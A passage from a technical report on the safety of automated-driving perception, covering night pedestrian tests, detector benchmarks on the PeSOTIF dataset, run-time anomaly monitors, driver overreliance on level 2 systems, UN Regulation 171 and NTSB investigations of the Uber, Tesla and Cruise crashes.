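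A good rating in the standard IIHS night test did not guarantee a good result in Kidd and Spivey's trials. According to Carrier Management (2025), an insurance trade publication, the CR-V had earned "advanced", the second-highest rating, and the Forester had earned "superior". The standard test ranked the two cars in the right order, but a buyer could not have told from "advanced" that the CR-V would hit the dummy in most of the trials.

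The AAA test instead used the fluorescent shirt and trousers with reflective material that road workers wear. At night, the Accord responded to the dummy in three of five runs with ordinary clothing and in none with the work clothes. If clothing made no difference, all three responses would fall in the ordinary-clothing runs by chance about one time in 12. The AAA result alone is suggestive, but the CR-V's failure with reflective strips makes it more credible, since both cars are Hondas.

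Across the four cars, high-visibility clothing raised the number of avoided night collisions from 12 to 13 out of 20. The Accord gave people dressed as road workers no protection, but averaging across models would make the clothing look harmless. That matters because the 2022 edition does not allow an unreasonable risk to specific road users in a known scenario.

Tests of whole cars can show the conditions in which a system fails, but not which component is at fault. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the sensors may be inadequate, or that the detection algorithms may be too brittle to handle the varied appearance of pedestrians at night. To find out which, an engineer would need the camera images and the detector's output from the failed runs.

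Engineers also cannot test many conditions together. Four outfits, three levels of lighting, two sizes of dummy, three speeds, and wet or dry roads make 144 combinations, or 720 runs per car at five runs each. Testing each condition separately would take fewer runs, but it can miss interactions like the one Kidd and Spivey found, where the benefit of extra light depended on what the dummy wore.

### Images chosen because they are difficult

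Images are much cheaper to test than cars. PeSOTIF, a public dataset from 2023, contains 1,126 frames that its makers selected to provoke perception errors. One part covers the environment and the other covers objects. The environment part has two groups:

- The "natural" group contains real recordings with disturbances such as rain, snow, airborne particles and difficult light.
- The "handcrafted" group contains real images to which people added disturbances, such as artificial glare.

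The object part of PeSOTIF contains common vehicles as well as unusual objects such as overturned trucks. Because the dataset's makers looked for difficult frames, a detector that misses a fifth of the objects in PeSOTIF may miss far fewer in ordinary traffic.

*A Comparative Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models for 2D Object Detection* (Zhou, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses PeSOTIF to compare ten general-purpose models that process both images and text with two purpose-built detectors, YOLOv5 and the newer RT-DETRv4. Each model had to list the objects in an image by class, position and size. The ten general-purpose models had no special training for the task.

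The table shows which system performed best on each part of the dataset. The precision columns give mean average precision. In the first, a box counts as correct if its overlap is at least 0.5. The last averages the results over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, so more exact boxes score higher.

| Part of PeSOTIF | Precision at 0.5 | Recall at 0.5 | Precision, 0.5 to 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All frames | Gemini 3 | Gemini 3 | RT-DETRv4 |
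| Environment, natural | Gemini 3 | Gemini 3 | Gemini 3 and RT-DETRv4 similar |
| Environment, handcrafted | YOLOv5 | RT-DETRv4 | RT-DETRv4 |
| Objects | Gemini 3 | Gemini 3 | RT-DETRv4 |

Google's Gemini 3 had an overall precision of 0.695 at the 0.5 threshold, ahead of ByteDance's Doubao at 0.535. On the stricter measure, Gemini 3 scored 0.407, slightly below RT-DETRv4 at 0.420. In natural bad conditions, the leading general-purpose models exceeded YOLOv5's recall by over 25%. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' use of context, which may help when rain or fog blurs an object's outline. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

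Much of the result depends on the rulers that Zhou and colleagues drew along the top and left edges of every image so that the models could read off coordinates. Without the rulers, Gemini 3's score at 0.5 fell from 0.695 to 0.525, and RT-DETRv4 beat all the general-purpose models on every measure. The models had evidently been recognising objects that they could not locate precisely, and a planner needs the location. Zhou and colleagues also did not ask the general-purpose models for confidence scores, which average precision uses to rank boxes, so the precision figures for the two kinds of system may not be fully comparable.

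The detectors ranked differently on the handcrafted images than on the natural ones. YOLOv5, the older detector, had the best precision at 0.5 with artificial disturbances, but Gemini 3 and RT-DETRv4 both beat it in natural bad conditions. The two groups contain different scenes, so the artificial disturbances may not be the only reason for the difference. Still, a manufacturer that tested detectors only on synthetic glare could have chosen the wrong one for real rain.

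The ten models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. Zhou and colleagues consider the ten too slow to drive a car in real time and suggest using them to check a conventional detector.

### When a single model sees and steers

Vision-language-action models take in camera images and output a path for the car, often with a written explanation such as "slow down because the lead vehicle is braking". When a model outputs no bounding boxes from which to count missed objects, engineers can test it by disturbing the images and measuring how far the path changes.

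In *When and How Severely*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested Alpamayo R1, an open model from NVIDIA, where both work. They applied eight disturbances to each of 1,996 recorded clips: four levels of random noise, two of artificial fog, one darkening and one brightening. The noise level $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the random values added to the pixels, presumably on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255. They defined the noise limit as the highest tested $\sigma$ at which the average path error stayed within 15% of its value on the clean images.

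Priyadershi and Frtunikj also measured severity. They took the runs in which a disturbance changed the written explanation and sorted them into six bands by how far the path moved. The last column of the table gives the share of these runs in the two highest bands.

| Driving task | Clips | Noise limit | 95% interval for the limit | Severe path changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the lane | 213 | 50 | 10 to 70 | 2.9% |
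| Following a vehicle | 475 | 50 | 30 to 70 | 3.0% |
| Passing | 177 | 70 | 30 to 70 | 3.3% |
| Turning right | 40 | 70 | 50 to 70 | 6.8% |
| Stopping at a signal | 302 | 70 | 50 to 70 | 11.8% |
| Crossing an intersection | 344 | 70 | 50 to 70 | 8.8% |
| Edging right around an obstacle | 7 | 30 | 30 to 70 | 13.6% |

Priyadershi and Frtunikj conclude that a single noise limit of 50 for all driving is too strict for four of the six tasks with enough clips. Their data support this only weakly, because all the intervals overlap. The overall limit was also nearly 70, the next level tested above 50. For the clips with a known task, the average error at $\sigma = 70$ was 2.214 metres, which exceeded the allowance of 2.209 metres by 5 millimetres.

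The difference in severity is more convincing. The explanation changed in about a quarter of the disturbed runs for both tasks. Among those runs, severe path changes were four times as common at stop signals as in lane keeping, even though the noise limit was higher at stop signals. Severe changes occurred in about 2.9% of all disturbed runs at stop signals and 0.8% in lane keeping. A likely reason for the difference is that a mistake about a signal turns "stop" into "go", while a mistake about a lane marking moves the car a little to one side.

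These percentages are not crash rates, because the model did not drive the car and a large change of path may be harmless on an empty road. The disturbances were also simpler than real ones. Random noise affects every pixel, while a raindrop on the lens blurs one patch and can stay there for many frames. Priyadershi and Frtunikj did not test missing or delayed frames.

A changed explanation was a useful warning sign because the path then moved, on average, 5.3 times as far as when the explanation stayed the same. The amount of wording that changed made no difference. A car on the road could not use this signal directly because it has no clean version of the image for comparison.

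### Detecting unfamiliar images

A run-time monitor has to work without such a comparison. One kind, an out-of-distribution detector, estimates whether an image resembles the training data. The simplest version uses the outputs of the network it supervises. If the network produces a value $v_j$ for each class $j$, the usual conversion into probabilities is

$$P(j) = \frac{e^{v_j}}{\sum_i e^{v_i}},$$

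and the anomaly score is $A = 1 - \max_j P(j)$. If the network gives "car" a probability of 0.97, the score is 0.03, and the monitor accepts the image. The weakness is that the probabilities always add up to 1. Shown something that belongs to none of its classes, a network may still give one of them a high probability.

In *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022), Henriksson, Berger and colleagues compared this method with two more elaborate ones, ODIN and OpenMax. ODIN rescales the network's outputs and alters the image slightly, which affects familiar and unfamiliar images differently. OpenMax adds an "unknown" class, using the distance from the training examples. The researchers trained four networks on small photographs of ten kinds of object, then mixed in images from other sources.

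Each monitor's score depended partly on its false alarms. The table shows the share of familiar images that the simplest method rejected when its threshold was set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones.

| Network | Unfamiliar photographs | House numbers | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 57% | 13% | 3% |
| VGG16 | 60% | 31% | 98% |
| WRN-28 | 46% | 27% | 4% |
| WRN-40 | 58% | 28% | 24% |

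With VGG16, the monitor failed to recognise random noise as unfamiliar, even though noise looks nothing like a photograph. ODIN and OpenMax did even worse. The study also measured the probability that an unfamiliar image receives a higher anomaly score than a familiar one, where 50% is no better than guessing. For VGG16 and noise, this probability was below 6% with both methods, so they nearly always rated noise as more familiar than the real photographs. With WRN-28, however, ODIN recognised noise almost perfectly. A maker therefore cannot assume that a monitor that works with one network will work with another.

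Henriksson and colleagues also found that the monitors improved almost linearly with the accuracy of the network they supervised. This is a problem for a safety argument that relies on monitors, because they work worst on the least accurate networks, where they are most needed.

All of these settings would raise too many false alarms to be useful for stopping a car. The best result for photographs in the table is a false-alarm rate of 46%. If one frame in 1,000 were unfamiliar, about 460 of every 1,000 frames would raise an alarm, and at most one of those alarms would be genuine. The experiment used tiny images without any traffic, and newer methods may do better. But choosing a threshold is still difficult in more recent work on driving data, such as Patel and Jung's lidar study.

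### Two monitors in a car park

By 2026, Aslam and colleagues had run two monitors on a Volkswagen ID.3 and staged difficult scenes in a German car park.

The "function monitor" compares the objects detected by a camera network and a lidar network. It checks only a zone around the car, whose size depends on speed, steering angle and braking distance, so that conflicting results for a distant tree do not stop the car. If the two networks' results differ too much in an object's class, distance or size, the monitor raises an alarm. In the test, the researchers stuck a picture of a car on a box and put the box in the road. The camera network detected a truck, the lidar network detected no vehicle, and the car made an emergency stop.

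The design calls for a majority vote among several networks. The test car had only two, so the monitor could detect a disagreement but could not determine which network was right. It also cannot detect an object that both networks miss, and Zendel and colleagues' recordings of road spray suggest that this is a real danger.

The anomaly monitor checks the camera image for unfamiliar scenes. An autoencoder is one type of network suited to this. It learns to compress and rebuild images like those in its training data and tends to rebuild unfamiliar things badly, so a large difference between the original and rebuilt images suggests an unfamiliar scene. When a person lay down in front of the car, the monitor raised an alarm and the car stopped. The researchers retrained the perception model with the recording and repeated the scene. This time the model recognised the person and the monitor raised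 no alarm.

The repetition shows that the car can learn from a particular recording, but not that it would recognise a different person lying on a different road. Aslam and colleagues describe the evaluation as qualitative and give no rates of missed or false alarms, so their results show that the monitors can work but not how reliably.

### From an alarm to a slower car

An alarm protects nobody unless the car can respond safely. Clause 8 of the 2019 text allows a maker to restrict a function when its sensors are impaired, and a monitor can tell the car when to apply the restriction. Controlled tests can then help set it. If $d$ is the distance at which the detector reliably finds a pedestrian, $t_r$ the reaction time and $a$ the braking, the car can stop in time only if

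$$v\,t_r + \frac{v^2}{2a} \leq d.$$

A car that reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 8 m/s² can travel at up to about 52 km/h and still stop within a detection distance of 20 metres. If track tests show that darkness halves that distance to 10 metres, the car has to slow to about 33 km/h.

Handing over to the driver takes longer. It may work in a snowstorm that builds over several minutes, but a car at 50 km/h covers 14 metres every second, so a driver who is not already watching could hardly react in time to a person lying just ahead.

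Aslam and colleagues propose a third response for cars that must handle an anomaly on their own. When the anomaly monitor raises an alarm, the car switches to a simpler perception system that uses fixed rules instead of a trained network. This system groups lidar points and looks for shapes of the right size, such as rectangles for vehicles and cylinders for pedestrians. Aslam and colleagues have not yet tested the switch. The person on the ground would be a good test, because a rule based on an upright cylinder might miss the pedestrian who triggered the alarm.

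The choice of response also determines how many false alarms are tolerable. If every alarm triggers an emergency stop, the earlier example of one needless braking per 100,000 km allows only one false alarm in 144 million frames, for a car that averages 50 km/h and has a camera running at 20 frames a second. More false alarms are tolerable if the car only slows gently, because a driver behind has time to adjust.

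## Studies of drivers and foreseeable misuse

The lane-keeping system in ISO's 2019 example passes its review because drivers hold the wheel and correct the camera's mistakes. Level 2 systems depend on the driver even more, because the driver must notice whatever the car's perception misses. A manufacturer that relies on this supervision needs evidence that drivers will provide it.

### Misuse and abuse

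In its 2019 text, ISO defines misuse as using a system in a way the manufacturer did not intend, and names overconfidence in the system as one cause. Direct misuse creates a hazard by itself. For example, a driver who thinks the system is on when it is off (mode confusion) may let go of the wheel, leaving nobody steering. Indirect misuse removes a safeguard against another problem. For example, if the camera loses the lane markings while the driver is reading a message, nobody corrects the steering. The 2022 edition has a subclause on analysing both.

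The 2019 text also describes a driver who activates a motorway function in a city, where the function does not detect a red light. An attentive driver could still brake, so this misuse is most dangerous when the driver has also stopped supervising.

The standard excludes abuse, which means deliberately altering the system. ISO lists a driver leaving the seat as intentional misuse, so engineers have to consider it, but a substitute hand on the steering wheel is abuse. The distinction is awkward because a maker can foresee both. In some cars, a weight on the wheel is enough to fool the sensor, according to Mütze (2024), in *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving*.

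The 2019 overview of hazard causes listed foreseeable misuse and poor interface design in the same row. The 2022 edition lists misuse as an external factor, but treats an interface that leaves users confused, overloaded or inattentive as a cause within the system. A manufacturer following that edition therefore cannot blame only the driver for inattention that its own design encourages.

### Guide words for people

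Annex E of the 2019 text adapts HAZOP guide words to human error. Engineers start with a performance limitation and ask who might misuse the system. They then go through three stages of behaviour: recognising what is happening, judging what to do, and acting. At each stage they consider the controls, the warnings, the car's movements and the road conditions.

In the annex's example, a car on a motorway cannot locate the lane boundary. It starts to leave the lane and prompts the driver to take over.

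| Stage | Guide word | General example | Entry for the lane departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Do not understand | Controls are too complicated | Driver does not know what the warning means |
| Recognition | False recognition | Too much information at once | Blank |
| Judgement | Misjudgement | Wrong impression | Blank |
| Action | Slip or mistake | Loss of concentration | Blank |
| Action | Intentional | Breaking traffic rules | Driver has left the seat |
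| Action | Unable | Hard to operate | Driver is inattentive or asleep |

Engineers have to supply the entries for their own system. Under "false recognition", they might enter a driver who mistakes the warning tone for a phone notification. The entries need different countermeasures. A clearer symbol helps a driver who does not understand the warning, but not one who is asleep.

The guide words overlap, since ISO gives dozing as an example of a slip but lists the sleeping driver under "unable". The overlap hardly matters when engineers are only looking for possible causes. A larger limitation is that the table contains no frequencies, so engineers have to get them from studies of drivers.

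### Taking over in a simulator

In a typical simulator experiment, volunteers use the automation until it fails or asks them to take over. The researchers record when each volunteer looks up, touches the wheel, and first steers or brakes. They can repeat the same dangerous situation for every volunteer without putting anyone at risk.

*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) cites two early simulator studies, from 1997 and 2012, which suggest that automating steering reduces drivers' attention more than adaptive cruise control does.

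Whether a takeover time is short enough depends on the time available. Suppose a car is 0.9 metres from the edge of its lane and drifts towards it at 0.5 m/s. It reaches the line after 1.8 seconds. If the driver needs 3 seconds to take over, the car will by then be 0.6 metres into the next lane.

This calculation assumes that the car warns the driver as soon as the drift begins. If a learned detector reports the lane boundary in the wrong place with high confidence, the car may give no warning, and the driver has to notice the drift before reacting. Experiments that measure only the response to a warning therefore underestimate how long such errors can last. Volunteers may also be more alert than ordinary drivers, because they know researchers are watching and probably expect something to happen.

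### A month with partial automation

On-road studies can show how behaviour changes as drivers get used to a system. Reagan and colleagues, from IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), lent two 2017 Volvo S90s to 29 drivers in the Boston area for four weeks each. The cars had Pilot Assist, a level 2 system that asks drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. Analysts used video to record what the drivers were doing, second by second, on motorways and similar roads.

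Volvo dealers updated the software twice during the project, so the researchers divided the drivers into three groups. The percentages below cover all driving on these roads above 40 km/h, with and without automation.

| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Software | Original | Steering assistance cut out less often | Hands-on warnings also became more urgent |
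| Visual-manual tasks, such as using a phone or eating | 13.4% | 11.8% | 22.6% |
| Phone or in-car controls only | 5.4% | 5.5% | 14.4% |
| Both hands off the wheel | 0.6% | 0.1% | 0.7% |

In the second fortnight, drivers were more likely to be doing a visual-manual task or to have both hands off the wheel when using Pilot Assist than when driving manually. Groups A and B were less attentive with Pilot Assist in the second fortnight than in the first, while Group C was inattentive from the start. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* reports that Group C's members were distracted for more than 30% of the time they used the system. Malay Mail (2024) reported the 30% as if it applied to all 29 drivers.

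Group C had the most urgent warnings and the most distraction, but the warnings may not have been the cause. The group was small, and its training had emphasised the system's benefits, whereas the other two groups had learned more about its limits. Reagan told IIHS that the researchers could not say for sure whether the software caused the differences.

An earlier analysis of ten drivers found that, after a month with Pilot Assist, the likelihood of their letting go of the wheel completely was over 12 times that in manual driving, according to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*. But this behaviour was rare in the 2024 study, where no group did it for more than 0.7% of its driving time. A large ratio can therefore still mean only a few seconds per hour.

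In a second study, 14 people who had never used partial automation each drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 with Autopilot for a month. They covered over 19,300 km with the system on and triggered 3,858 attention warnings, or about one every 5 km, according to *Drivers more likely to be distracted while using partial automation tech*. They usually responded by nudging the steering wheel, after about three seconds on average. Later in the month they responded faster, and fewer warnings escalated. The drivers may simply have learned how to silence the warnings, which a maker that counted only escalated warnings would see as an improvement.

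Both studies used few drivers and cars that are now old. *Prevalence of Drowsy & Distracted Driving While Using Partial Driving Automation* (AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 2025) announced a study of more than 230 drivers, each observed for up to 18 months. The study will also examine whether people switch the automation on because they plan to do something else or feel drowsy. If they do, some of the distraction would have happened anyway, and comparisons with manual driving overstate the automation's effect.

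### What owners think the car can do

*Habits attitudes and expectations of regular users of partial driving* surveyed 200 users of General Motors' Super Cruise, 202 of Tesla's Autopilot and 202 of Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. Although all three are level 2 systems, 53% of the Super Cruise users, 42% of the Autopilot users and 12% of the ProPILOT users said they were comfortable treating their vehicles as fully self-driving, according to Automotive Fleet's *Partial Automation Prompts Multitasking in Early Adopters* (2022).

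The researchers partly blame names and advertising. In the passage quoted in Streetsblog SF's *Drivers mostly men rely way too much on those automated driving systems* (2022), they argue that "Autopilot" makes the system sound more capable than it is, while "ProPILOT Assist" suggests that it helps a driver. They also mention television adverts in which Super Cruise drivers clap along to a song.

Super Cruise allows hands-free driving, which may explain part of its high figure. The comparison between Autopilot and ProPILOT is fairer because both required hands on the wheel. The gap between them is far too large to be chance, but the name may not be the only cause, since the cars and their buyers also differ.

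The systems also respond differently when the driver steers. Autopilot and Super Cruise stop centring the car in its lane, while ProPILOT and Ford's BlueCruise stay on during small corrections. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* describes a later survey of 1,260 owners that compared the two designs. The results favoured systems that stay on, which is plausible because a driver who has to reactivate the system after every correction has a reason not to touch the wheel. But the owners reported their own behaviour, and they did not choose their cars at random.

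### Why fewer errors may not mean fewer crashes

If $\lambda$ is the rate of dangerous perception errors and $q$ is the share of them that the driver fails to correct, the rate of uncorrected errors is

$$R = \lambda q.$$

Suppose a detector makes one dangerous error every 100 km and the driver fails to correct one in 1,000, so an uncorrected error occurs every 100,000 km. The maker retrains the detector, which now makes one error every 10,000 km. But the driver now rarely has to intervene, pays less attention and misses one error in 20. An uncorrected error then occurs every 200,000 km, so cutting the detector's errors by 99% has only halved the risk. If the driver missed one error in five, the risk would be twice what it was before the retraining.

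This effect has a limit because a driver can, at worst, miss every error. In the example, a detector more than 1,000 times better than the original would reduce the risk even if the driver were asleep. The dangerous range is between these two detectors, where the system works well enough that people stop watching but still makes too many errors to drive unsupervised.

The numbers are invented, and the studies of Volvo and Tesla drivers did not measure $q$. The first Volvo update comes closest to a natural experiment, because it kept the steering assistance on in more places. Group B, which drove with the update, was no more distracted overall than Group A, but each group had ten drivers, too few for this result to confirm or refute the effect.

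Engineers have to allow for foreseeable misuse. The formula in Annex C of the 2022 edition includes the probability that nobody can control a hazardous situation. If a maker estimates that probability from a trial of an earlier system that made more errors, it may overestimate how well drivers will supervise the new one. Professional test drivers are also a poor guide to how customers will behave, because watching the system is their job.

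### What UN Regulation 171 requires

UN Regulation 171 covers driver control assistance systems, which help with steering and speed while the driver remains responsible. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) administers the regulation, which took effect in September 2024. The introduction to UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) describes the overreliance problem: "The better the system, the more likely the driver is to trust" it and supervise less.

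Under the older Regulation 79, cars only had to check for hands on the wheel. The original version of Regulation 171 added monitoring of the driver's gaze and shortened the time before each warning. The table shows the maximum times for a driver who never responds, at speeds above 10 km/h.

| | Regulation 79 | Regulation 171, original version |
|---|---|---|
| Hands off: first warning | 15 s | 5 s, or 10 s if the eyes are on the road |
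| Hands off: stronger warning | 30 s | 15 s, or 20 s |
| Hands off: final response | System switches off after 60 s | Car begins a safe stop after 25 s, or 30 s |
| Eyes away: first warning | None | 5 s |
| Eyes away: stronger warning | None | 8 s |
| Eyes away: instruction to take control | None | 13 s |
| Eyes away: final response | None | Car begins a safe stop after 18 s |

After the driver looks away, a car at 120 km/h travels 167 metres in the 5 seconds before the first gaze warning, and 600 metres before it has to begin a safe stop. Mütze, of the European Transport Safety Council, called for a limit of 2 seconds. He cites a 2006 study of everyday driving, which found that looking away from the road for more than 2 seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash.

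The regulation also addresses mode confusion. The system must be off each time the driver starts the car, and only a deliberate action may turn it on. When the driver turns it off, no other system may automatically take over continuous steering or speed control. Drivers could still be confused about when speed control resumes. It stays off after the driver brakes harder than the system, until the driver reactivates it, but it resumes by itself after the driver accelerates.

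UNECE has since allowed these systems to do more. A first set of amendments allowed manoeuvres that the car starts itself and let some systems skip hands-on requests (UNECE, *UN R171*, 2024). It became binding on 26 September 2025 for the countries that apply the regulation (United Nations, 2025). In June 2026, countries adopted a second set, which extends system-initiated manoeuvres beyond motorways and strengthens driver monitoring (UNECE, *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*, 2026). If the same six-month objection period applies, the second set cannot become binding before late December 2026.

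During the negotiations, China asked for evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, and Norway raised a similar question. According to UNECE's *UN R171* (2026), the chair of the task force that drafted the amendments replied that each phase added uses and was not meant to correct safety deficiencies. This reply explains why the amendments exist but is not evidence that drivers supervise well under the existing rules.

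### Which safeguards work?

Hands-on sensing misses most distraction. The Volvo drivers had both hands off the wheel less than 1% of the time but spent 12% to 23% of the time on other tasks, so they usually did those tasks with at least one hand on the wheel. The Tesla drivers' nudges show a further weakness, since a sensor that measures force on the wheel does not detect whether the driver is looking at the road.

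Eye tracking covers more of the problem. Regulation 171 does not count the dashboard as an area relevant to driving, so a long look at it should trigger a warning. But a driver who repeatedly looks away for 4.9 seconds and back for 0.2 seconds would be looking away 96% of the time. The regulation requires manufacturers to address repeated glances but does not specify how many are too many. Distraction remains a problem in cars designed for hands-free driving. Before one fatal crash involving BlueCruise, the driver had been searching for navigation on the car's screen, according to the MIT Center for Transportation and Logistics' *NTSB Investigation into Fatal BlueCruise Crashes Highlights Opportunity for Human-Aware Technology* (2026).

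UNECE acknowledges that cameras also cannot detect a driver who is looking at the road but thinking about something else. Researchers can measure this more directly by recording brain activity, though the equipment would be impractical in a customer's car. In AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior*, they did so while 30 drivers responded to test signals.

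IIHS rates how well cars monitor drivers' attention. Nearly all of the 14 ratings it had published by the time of the Volvo and Tesla studies were poor, according to Motor1's *IIHS: Drivers 'More Likely To Multitask' When Using Advanced Driving Assists*. These ratings compare safeguards, so a better rating is not direct evidence of fewer crashes.

A lock-out prevents an inattentive driver from using the system again. Regulation 171 requires the maker to disable the system for the rest of the trip once the car has twice begun a safe stop because the driver did not respond, if not sooner. The Tesla drivers usually responded long before that point. All 14 drivers also had the same safeguards, so the study could not isolate the effect of a lock-out.

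Restricting the system to suitable roads works only if the car can recognise them. Volvo's manual described Pilot Assist as mainly for motorways, but the car did not prevent its use elsewhere. Regulation 171 requires a system to stop assisting when it detects that it has left its operating conditions. If it cannot detect a particular limit, the maker must convince the approval authority that this is safe. Countries still disagree about which roads are suitable. According to UNECE's *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026), China objected that a proposed category of "highway-like" roads was incompatible with its road classification, and Norway asked what safety benefit the category would bring.

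Regulation 171 also prohibits manufacturers from misleading customers about what the system can do. The survey results support this rule, but they do not show how much owners' behaviour would change if only the system's name were changed.

### Where the maker's duty ends

According to UNECE, responsibility for control never passes from the driver to a driver control assistance system. The suppliers' association CLEPA supports keeping responsibility with the driver, along with measures to keep drivers engaged and explain the system's limits. The argument for driver responsibility is that the driver has agreed to supervise, can override the car at any time, and is the only one who knows whether they are paying attention. If makers took over responsibility, drivers might supervise even less.

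ETSC considers this division between driver and car unrealistic. In its *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door* (2026), Mütze objects that the driver remains fully liable while the car takes over more of the work. He calls asking people to monitor a machine for long periods and then intervene in a split second "a recipe for disaster". IIHS also wants stronger safeguards.

ETSC has the better case for a SOTIF argument, because ISO 21448 concerns whether the risk was reasonable before a crash, not who pays after it. After the Volvo and Tesla studies, no maker can plausibly call phone use at level 2 unforeseeable. Makers therefore have to estimate how often their customers will fail to supervise the system and include those failures in the residual risk. Regulation 171 requires makers to take "effective measures" against foreseeable misuse, and goes further than ISO 21448 by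 including unauthorised changes to the system. However, its monitoring rules limit how long a driver may look away before a warning, but not how often.

The regulation also relies on the driver to make up for what the system cannot do. UNECE accepts that some manoeuvres may not fully comply with every country's traffic rules, and treats the driver's involvement as compensating for this. That becomes harder to defend as the car does more by itself. Norway warned in January 2026 that hands-free driving and system-initiated manoeuvres could bring assistance systems too close to automated ones, even though the driver still has to supervise them. On 24 June 2026 the UN adopted separate rules for fully autonomous vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026).

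## Crash investigations

After a serious crash in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency, may examine the vehicles, read their logs and interview the people involved. It identifies a "probable cause" and contributing factors, then recommends changes, but it does not assign blame and cannot enforce its recommendations. The NTSB does not sort causes the way ISO 21448 does, so placing its cases on the standard's causal chain takes some interpretation.

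### Tempe, 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 test car that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The road had street lighting but no crosswalk at that point, and the car approached at 72 km/h. The log in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) shows how the software interpreted her at each moment.

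| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the neighbouring lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
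| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The radar first detected her when she was about 107 metres away, so range was not the problem. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and could no longer detect that she was moving sideways. It instead assumed that vehicles and bicycles follow their lane and that unknown objects stay where they are. Under these assumptions, it did not predict that she would be in the car's path until she had almost reached it.

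The software also was not designed to expect people to cross away from a crosswalk. It could still predict such a crossing from a person's measured speed, but only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian, and it never classified this woman as one. The unstable classification was a performance insufficiency. Discarding the history and leaving out jaywalkers were insufficiencies of specification.

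Two further rules then prevented hard braking. When avoiding a collision required more than 7 m/s², the software waited one second, in case the alarm was false or the operator took over. If full braking could no longer prevent the collision after that second, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gently rather than braking hard to soften the impact. The car hit the woman at 63 km/h.

The one-second wait has received much of the attention, but it also mattered that Uber allowed the deceleration to rise by only 5 m/s² each second. A rough calculation from the logged speeds suggests that braking immediately, 1.2 seconds before impact, would have reduced the impact speed only to about 56 km/h under that limit, and to about 37 km/h under the limit of 20 m/s² per second that Uber later adopted.

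Uber's main safeguard was the operator in the driver's seat. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down from about six seconds before the impact until one second before it. According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and respond. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritise between the two systems' commands.

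NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak supervision of operators, the pedestrian's crossing, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. NTSB recommended that Uber complete a safety management system, that Arizona review applications before allowing tests, and that NHTSA make developers' safety self-assessments compulsory and evaluate them.

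### Williston and Delray Beach, 2016 and 2019

In May 2016 a Tesla Model S with Autopilot engaged drove into a lorry near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. The following year the NTSB criticised Tesla for letting drivers use the system outside the environment it was designed for, as Claims Journal (2019) reports. The NTSB also recommended that six manufacturers, including Tesla, limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for and improve how they sense whether drivers are paying attention.

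A similar crash happened almost three years later, at 6:17 a.m. on 1 March 2019, in Delray Beach, Florida. A Tesla Model 3 was travelling south on a divided highway. A lorry came out of a private driveway and began to cross the southbound lanes to turn left, according to NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*. The car went under the trailer at about 110 km/h, and the impact tore off its roof and killed the driver. The car came to rest almost 500 metres further on, Heavy Duty Trucking reports.

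The driver switched Autopilot on 10 seconds before the impact and did not have his hands on the wheel for the last 8 seconds, according to Consumer Reports' *Tesla Driver in Fatal March Crash Was Using Autopilot, NTSB Says*. At 110 km/h, a car covers about 240 metres in 8 seconds. Neither the driver nor the car braked.

Tesla told the investigators that it had not designed the car's collision warning and emergency braking to respond to crossing traffic. This was a gap in the specification for any car driven on roads with junctions and driveways. The camera system also had a performance insufficiency, since it did not consistently track the lorry as it crossed. Better tracking alone might not have helped, because the emergency braking was not designed to act on the detection of a crossing vehicle.

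In its 2020 final report on the Delray Beach crash, the NTSB attributed the collision to the lorry driver's failure to give way and the car driver's inattention, which it blamed on overreliance on Autopilot. It listed Tesla's failure to limit where drivers could use the system as a contributing factor. After the Williston crash, a lorry crossing a highway was clearly a known hazardous scenario (area 2) under the standard. Tesla could have changed the function or restricted it to roads without cross traffic, but it did neither in time and relied on the driver.

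### San Francisco, 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of an empty robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi braked but hit her and stopped. It then pulled towards the side of the road, dragging her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find out why its car moved after hitting a pedestrian, and published Exponent's analysis in January 2024. The software had detected a collision but misjudged the pedestrian's position, so it classified the collision as a side impact. Its rules required the car to leave the traffic lane after a side impact, but to stay where it was after a frontal one. A side camera captured the woman's feet and lower legs, but the software did not classify or track them as part of a person.

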